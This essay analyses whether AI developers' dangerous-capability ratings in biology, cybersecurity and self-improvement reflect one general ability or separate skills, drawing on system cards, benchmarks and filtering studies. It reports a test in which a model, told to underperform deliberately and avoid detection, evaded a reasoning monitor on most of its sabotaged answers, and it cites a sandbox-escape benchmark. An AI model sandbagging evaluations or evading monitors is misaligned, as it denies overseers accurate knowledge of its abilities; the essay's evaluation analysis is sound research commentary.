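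The two companies' lists of dangers differ. OpenAI handles persuasion outside its framework, so it would not assign an exceptionally manipulative model a level for manipulation, while DeepMind could. Separate levels show that a model's abilities are uneven only if the list includes the relevant danger.

### Different ratings from a single ability

GPT-6 Astra is Critical in one field, High in another and below High in the third. A single ability could produce all three ratings, so they don't by themselves show that models differ in several ways. OpenAI's thresholds may be at different points on one scale, just as one fairground ride may require a height of 1.2 metres and another 1.4 metres. A child of 1.3 metres can go on only the first, although height is the only requirement for both.

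All of OpenAI's ratings in the table fit that explanation. As general ability increases, a model becomes High in biology, then High in cybersecurity, then Critical in cybersecurity, then High in self-improvement. The explanation would be contradicted if one model were rated higher than another in one area but lower in a different area. For example, a model could be High in self-improvement but only High in cybersecurity, while GPT-6 Astra is Critical in cybersecurity but below High in self-improvement. OpenAI has not rated any such pair.

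The general scores of the newest models fit as well. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6 Astra 57 points each on the Intelligence Index, an average of many benchmarks, and GPT-6.2 Astra 5 points more. GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6 Astra have the same three ratings. GPT-6.2 Astra has one higher rating, for self-improvement, as OpenAI confirms in a statement in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

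This is weak support for one dimension, though. One company built all these models, mostly by improving on the previous one, so nearly every skill rose with each release. The levels are also very broad. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* gives Sol, Terra and Luna the same ratings, although OpenAI describes only Sol and Terra as able to find vulnerabilities and pieces of working attacks. Differences between skills that are too small to move a model across a threshold don't show up in the ratings, so the underlying scores are better evidence.

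### Four points of general capability

Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, four points above GPT-5.6 Sol's 162. At the recent pace, a four-point gain takes between three and four months. If general capability closely predicted dangerous skills, cybersecurity and biology skills should both have improved moderately.

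| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| **Cybersecurity** | | |
| FrontierCyber (attacks on real software and hardware) | 15% | 38% |
| CyScenarioBench (long attacks, average success) | 27% | 59% |
| Sandbox Bench (escaping from restricted software) | 5% | 45% |
| SRE-Bench (working out how a program functions without its source code) | 69% | 99% |
| **Biology** | | |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 66.5% | 65.9% |
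| WCB (another biology test) | 67.6% | 61.6% |
| Predicting which viral shells assemble (correlation with laboratory results) | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| Predicting how mutations change a human protein (R²) | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Reproducing published biological AI models | 69% | 83% |

Cybersecurity scores improved greatly, while biology scores hardly changed except on two tests. One of these, reproducing published AI models, depends heavily on programming. The figures come from OpenAI and two outside testers whose results it published, the nonprofit SecureBio and the security company Irregular. Some biology scores leave out questions a model refused to answer, and GPT-6 Astra refuses more often, so small differences in those scores mean little.

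Epoch's formula gives a rough idea of how unusual the cybersecurity gain is. Four points of capability would raise a score from 15% to 29% on a benchmark with a slope as steep as that of the ARC-AGI puzzles, but only to 20% on one with WeirdML's gentler slope. GPT-6 Astra's 38% on FrontierCyber is above both, so general progress probably explains only part of the rise. The comparison is loose because nobody has published a slope for FrontierCyber, and the gap between the models could be several points larger or smaller than four.

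The contrast is even sharper on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated, well-defended corporate network. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every test, GPT-6 Astra completed eleven before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed all twelve.

A jump from none to eleven can come from a smaller gain in skill. Suppose an attack has 30 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the attack 4% of the time, and one that succeeds 99% of the time completes it 74% of the time. A moderate, general gain in reliability could therefore look like a sudden new ability. This makes the range poor evidence for a separate cyber ability, though the distinction hardly matters for safety, since an attacker cares about completed attacks.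 A smooth general index can also give little warning of when a long task becomes feasible.

Specialised training can produce large jumps too. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model built for coding, scored 76% three months later.

The next release repeated the pattern in biology. GPT-6.2 Astra gained 5 points on Artificial Analysis' index, yet SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes in biology and no distinct step up. Mowshowitz notes that the model's scores fell slightly on the tests OpenAI uses for the High level and rose slightly overall on the tests for the Critical level.

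Across a wide range of models, general capability is a much better guide. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues compared many language models on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Scores correlated closely with a general capability score calculated from ordinary benchmarks, as one would expect if small models know little about anything and large ones know a lot about most things. The correlation doesn't help much in comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra, which both know a great deal.

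### What a correlation of 0.9 leaves open

Suppose that general capability and a dangerous skill correlate at 0.9 across models, more closely than most benchmarks do. Both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a model is dangerous if its skill is above 1. For a model with general score *g*, the skill is then normally distributed with

mean = 0.9g

standard deviation = √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.44

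A model with a general score of 0.8 has an expected skill of 0.72, which is 0.64 standard deviations below the threshold, so it has a 26% chance of being dangerous. A model with a general score of 1.2 has an expected skill of 1.08, just above the threshold, and a 43% chance of not being dangerous. A cutoff at a general score of 1 would clear the first model and restrict the second, and either decision would often be wrong.

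The general score predicts danger well for models far from the threshold. A model with a score of 2 has a 97% chance of being dangerous, while a model with a score of 0 has a 1% chance. The score is unreliable only for models near the threshold, where a developer most needs an answer.

General capability is a weaker guide when we compare only leading models, for the same reason that a narrow range of models weakens a general factor. If their general scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, and the part of hacking skill that general capability doesn't explain varies as much as before, the correlation between the two falls from 0.9 across all models to 0.53 among the leading ones. General capability can therefore predict hacking skill very well across all models but barely help in choosing between this year's best three.

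### Taking a skill out of a model

Developers can also weaken the link on purpose. When the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed material about cyberattacks to limit misuse. In October 2026, The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* reported that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model scored 33%.

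The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, so the removal had an effect. But the filtered model still scored 48 points higher than its predecessor. Most of the improvement evidently came from other training, probably in programming and in working through long tasks, which Moonshot could hardly remove without ruining the product. In this case, a dangerous skill mostly rose with general ability even though the developer tried to limit that skill.

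Biology may be easier to separate. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on text filtered to remove material relevant to biological threats. The filtered models lacked much of the dangerous knowledge and did as well as the others on unrelated tests. They also resisted attempts to restore it through further training on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. However, they could still use dangerous information that someone supplied in the prompt or that they might find with a search tool.

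The results probably differ because the biology tests mostly measured specific knowledge, whereas hacking tests measure how well a model uses skills it also needs for ordinary software work. But the two cases differ in too many other ways to establish this. The biology models were small, and they were tested on answering questions rather than on long practical tasks. A large model might work out some of the missing biology from what remains in its training data.

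Filtering matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because their developers can't monitor users or block requests. Estimates suggest that these models lag further behind closed ones in cybersecurity than in general. On 16 October, Epoch AI (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated the cybersecurity lag at six to seven months. On 3 December, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from Artificial Analysis scores that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public.

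The two estimates use different benchmarks and methods, so the gap of about three months between them doesn't show that open-weight models are further behind in hacking than in everything else. Moonshot also published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, after Epoch's estimate. That model scored 81% on a hacking test where its predecessor scored 33%, so its release may well have shortened the cybersecurity lag too. A proper comparison would measure both lags on the same day, for the same models and with the same method.

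### General capability in place of a biology test

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic relies on general capability for one decision about biology but not for another. It treated the model as past the first of its two weapons thresholds, which covers known chemical and biological weapons, partly because the model is more capable than earlier models it had already treated as past that threshold.

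This is reasonable because a model well beyond the first threshold in general ability is very likely to be beyond it in biology too, just as a general score of 2 gave a 97% chance in the normal distribution example. Repeating every test for each new model would probably change nothing, and wrongly removing the safeguards would be much worse than keeping them unnecessarily.

The argument does carry old uncertainty forward. Anthropic first applied its stronger safeguards, to Claude Opus 4, only as a precaution. If each later model inherits that status from the one before, all their classifications may depend on an inconclusive test of a much weaker model. Models have improved so much that this hardly matters now for the first threshold, but the same reasoning would be less convincing for a skill that general progress doesn't reliably improve.

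For novel weapons, Anthropic looked at specific weaknesses instead, and concluded that Mythos 5.1 still makes too many mistakes that are hard to catch. Most expert reviewers thought it could do most steps of a project but left narrow gaps. Some rated it as highly as a knowledgeable specialist, but none considered it a world-leading expert. Anthropic wasn't fully confident in its conclusion, so it kept strong biological safeguards.

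General improvement would have been a poor argument here, because the model's biology scores changed in both directions. Compared with the best earlier Claude result on each test, Mythos 5.1 improved from 72.5% to 77.6% in bioinformatics, from 42% to 46% in protein design and from 67% to 70% in finding faults in laboratory protocols, but fell from 80% to 77% in understanding protocols. These changes are small, and nobody could have told from an index of general capability which skills had improved.

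Anthropic was similarly cautious about cyberattacks, which it grades in tiers outside its main policy. It judged that Mythos 5.1 was approaching the second tier, at which a model can carry out whole operations on its own, and applied safeguards as if the model had reached it. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra, also released in September, as Critical. The companies' labels differ more than their precautions, so a reader who compared only the labels could easily overestimate the difference between the models.

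### The cost of caution

Precautions against a model that might not be dangerous mostly burden people with legitimate work to do. Biologists get refusals or a weaker model's answers, and security researchers lose help finding flaws that attackers may find first.

Suppose a developer has only a general score and wants to exempt a model from safeguards only if the chance that it is dangerous is at most 5%. With the correlation of 0.9, it would need a cutoff at a general score of about 0.31. This would catch around 97% of dangerous models, but it would put safeguards on 38% of all models when only 16% are dangerous. About six in ten of the restricted models would be harmless. A direct test of the dangerous skill would remove many of these false alarms, which is the main practical argument for paying for such tests.

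That argument depends on the direct test being trustworthy, and models may come to do badly on purpose. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on WMDP, the model's accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests show that the model can do this when instructed, not that it does so unprompted. Still, OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did.

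A general score is useful as a cross-check in this situation. In the example, a model with a general score of 1.2 should have a dangerous skill level of about 1.08. A score of −0.2 on the direct test would be nearly three standard deviations below that, and the developer should find out why. The reason might be harmless, such as filtered training data. The check would also fail if a model held back on every test by a similar amount. But it takes almost no effort, and it is a reason to keep both kinds of measurement.

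### Several skills inside one level

Separate levels for biology and cybersecurity avoid one kind of averaging, but each field contains several skills. OpenAI uses four tests for the High level in biology. It compares the model's scores with those of experts, usually the score that 80% of them fall below. GPT-6 Astra's results were as follows:

| Test | Expert threshold | Score | Score if refusals count as correct |
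|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Correcting errors in published protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Correcting errors in unpublished protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

The model is twice as good as strong experts on one test and worse than them on another. Whether it passes the test of hands-on knowledge could depend on how OpenAI treats refusals. Of the 60 questions, the model answered 38 correctly, refused 16 and got 6 wrong. OpenAI counts refusals as successes to get an upper limit on what the model knows. Without the refusals, the model's score is 86%, which is still above the threshold.

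GPT-6 Astra's scores on the four newer tests for the Critical level were also uneven, but all fell below the thresholds. It scored 0.53 against a threshold of 0.60 on predicting which viral shells assemble, and 0.45 against 0.75 on predicting which cells certain bat coronaviruses could enter. These gaps are less exact than they look, because OpenAI set some of the thresholds partly by surveying 14 outside experts and says that setting them is difficult.

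Cybersecurity is just as varied. In Irregular's tests of single skills, GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time at finding and exploiting flaws and at simulated network attacks, but only 52% of the time at avoiding detection. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI's experts saw the model break into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system without guidance, in runs lasting half a day to more than a day and using up to 64 copies of the model at once. The extra time and computing power may explain the difference. The Critical rating is based on what the model achieved under the most favourable conditions, which is sensible for a safety rule but doesn't reflect its typical performance.

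The self-improvement rating has the same problem and is based on less data. GPT-6 Astra fixed 32 of 41 real bugs (78%) from OpenAI's research experiments, which was below the company's threshold for High. With so few bugs, the true rate could plausibly be from 63% to 88%. The model did well at speeding up the training of a small language model, but OpenAI points out that this doesn't show it could design and carry out a training run at the largest scale.

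How a developer should combine several skills into one level depends on how those skills produce harm. Imagine a harmful project with five stages, where one failure ends the project. Model A has an 80% chance of success at each stage. Model B has a 95% chance at four of them and only 20% at the fifth, so both average 80%. A novice who relies on the model at every stage completes the project 33% of the time with A and 16% with B, which makes A more dangerous in a novice's hands. But a specialist who can handle the fifth stage without help succeeds 41% of the time with A and 81% with B, so B is the more dangerous model for that person to have.

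An average over the five skills would miss both facts. A level based on the weakest skill would suit the risk from novices, and one based on the strongest skills would suit the risk from specialists. OpenAI's definitions partly reflect this, because the High level in biology concerns helping novices create known threats, while the Critical level includes helping experts create new ones. Ranking Critical above High still assumes that a model that can help experts can also help novices. That is probably true of general assistants, but a specialised biological design program could help experts and no one else.

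OpenAI is now measuring more of the separate skills. Its biological threat models include five possible bottlenecks: having new ideas, designing something novel, helping in the laboratory, helping with operations and automating laboratory work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three new exploratory tests that cover some of them. In one, a model has to predict whether experiments will support a hypothesis. In another, it has to invent new methods in computational biology, and in the third it has to carry out laboratory work in simulation.

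Dividing dangers more finely leaves less evidence for each level. The prediction test uses 21 unpublished experimental results, and a model that guessed yes or no at random would get 14 or more right about 9% of the time. Developers would also need a defensible threshold for every skill, although they already find it hard to set one for a whole field. A further division is worthwhile mainly when it would change what the developer does. Separate thresholds for known and novel weapons are useful because the two may require different restrictions. If two laboratory skills would trigger the same safeguards, the developer can report both scores and keep a single level.
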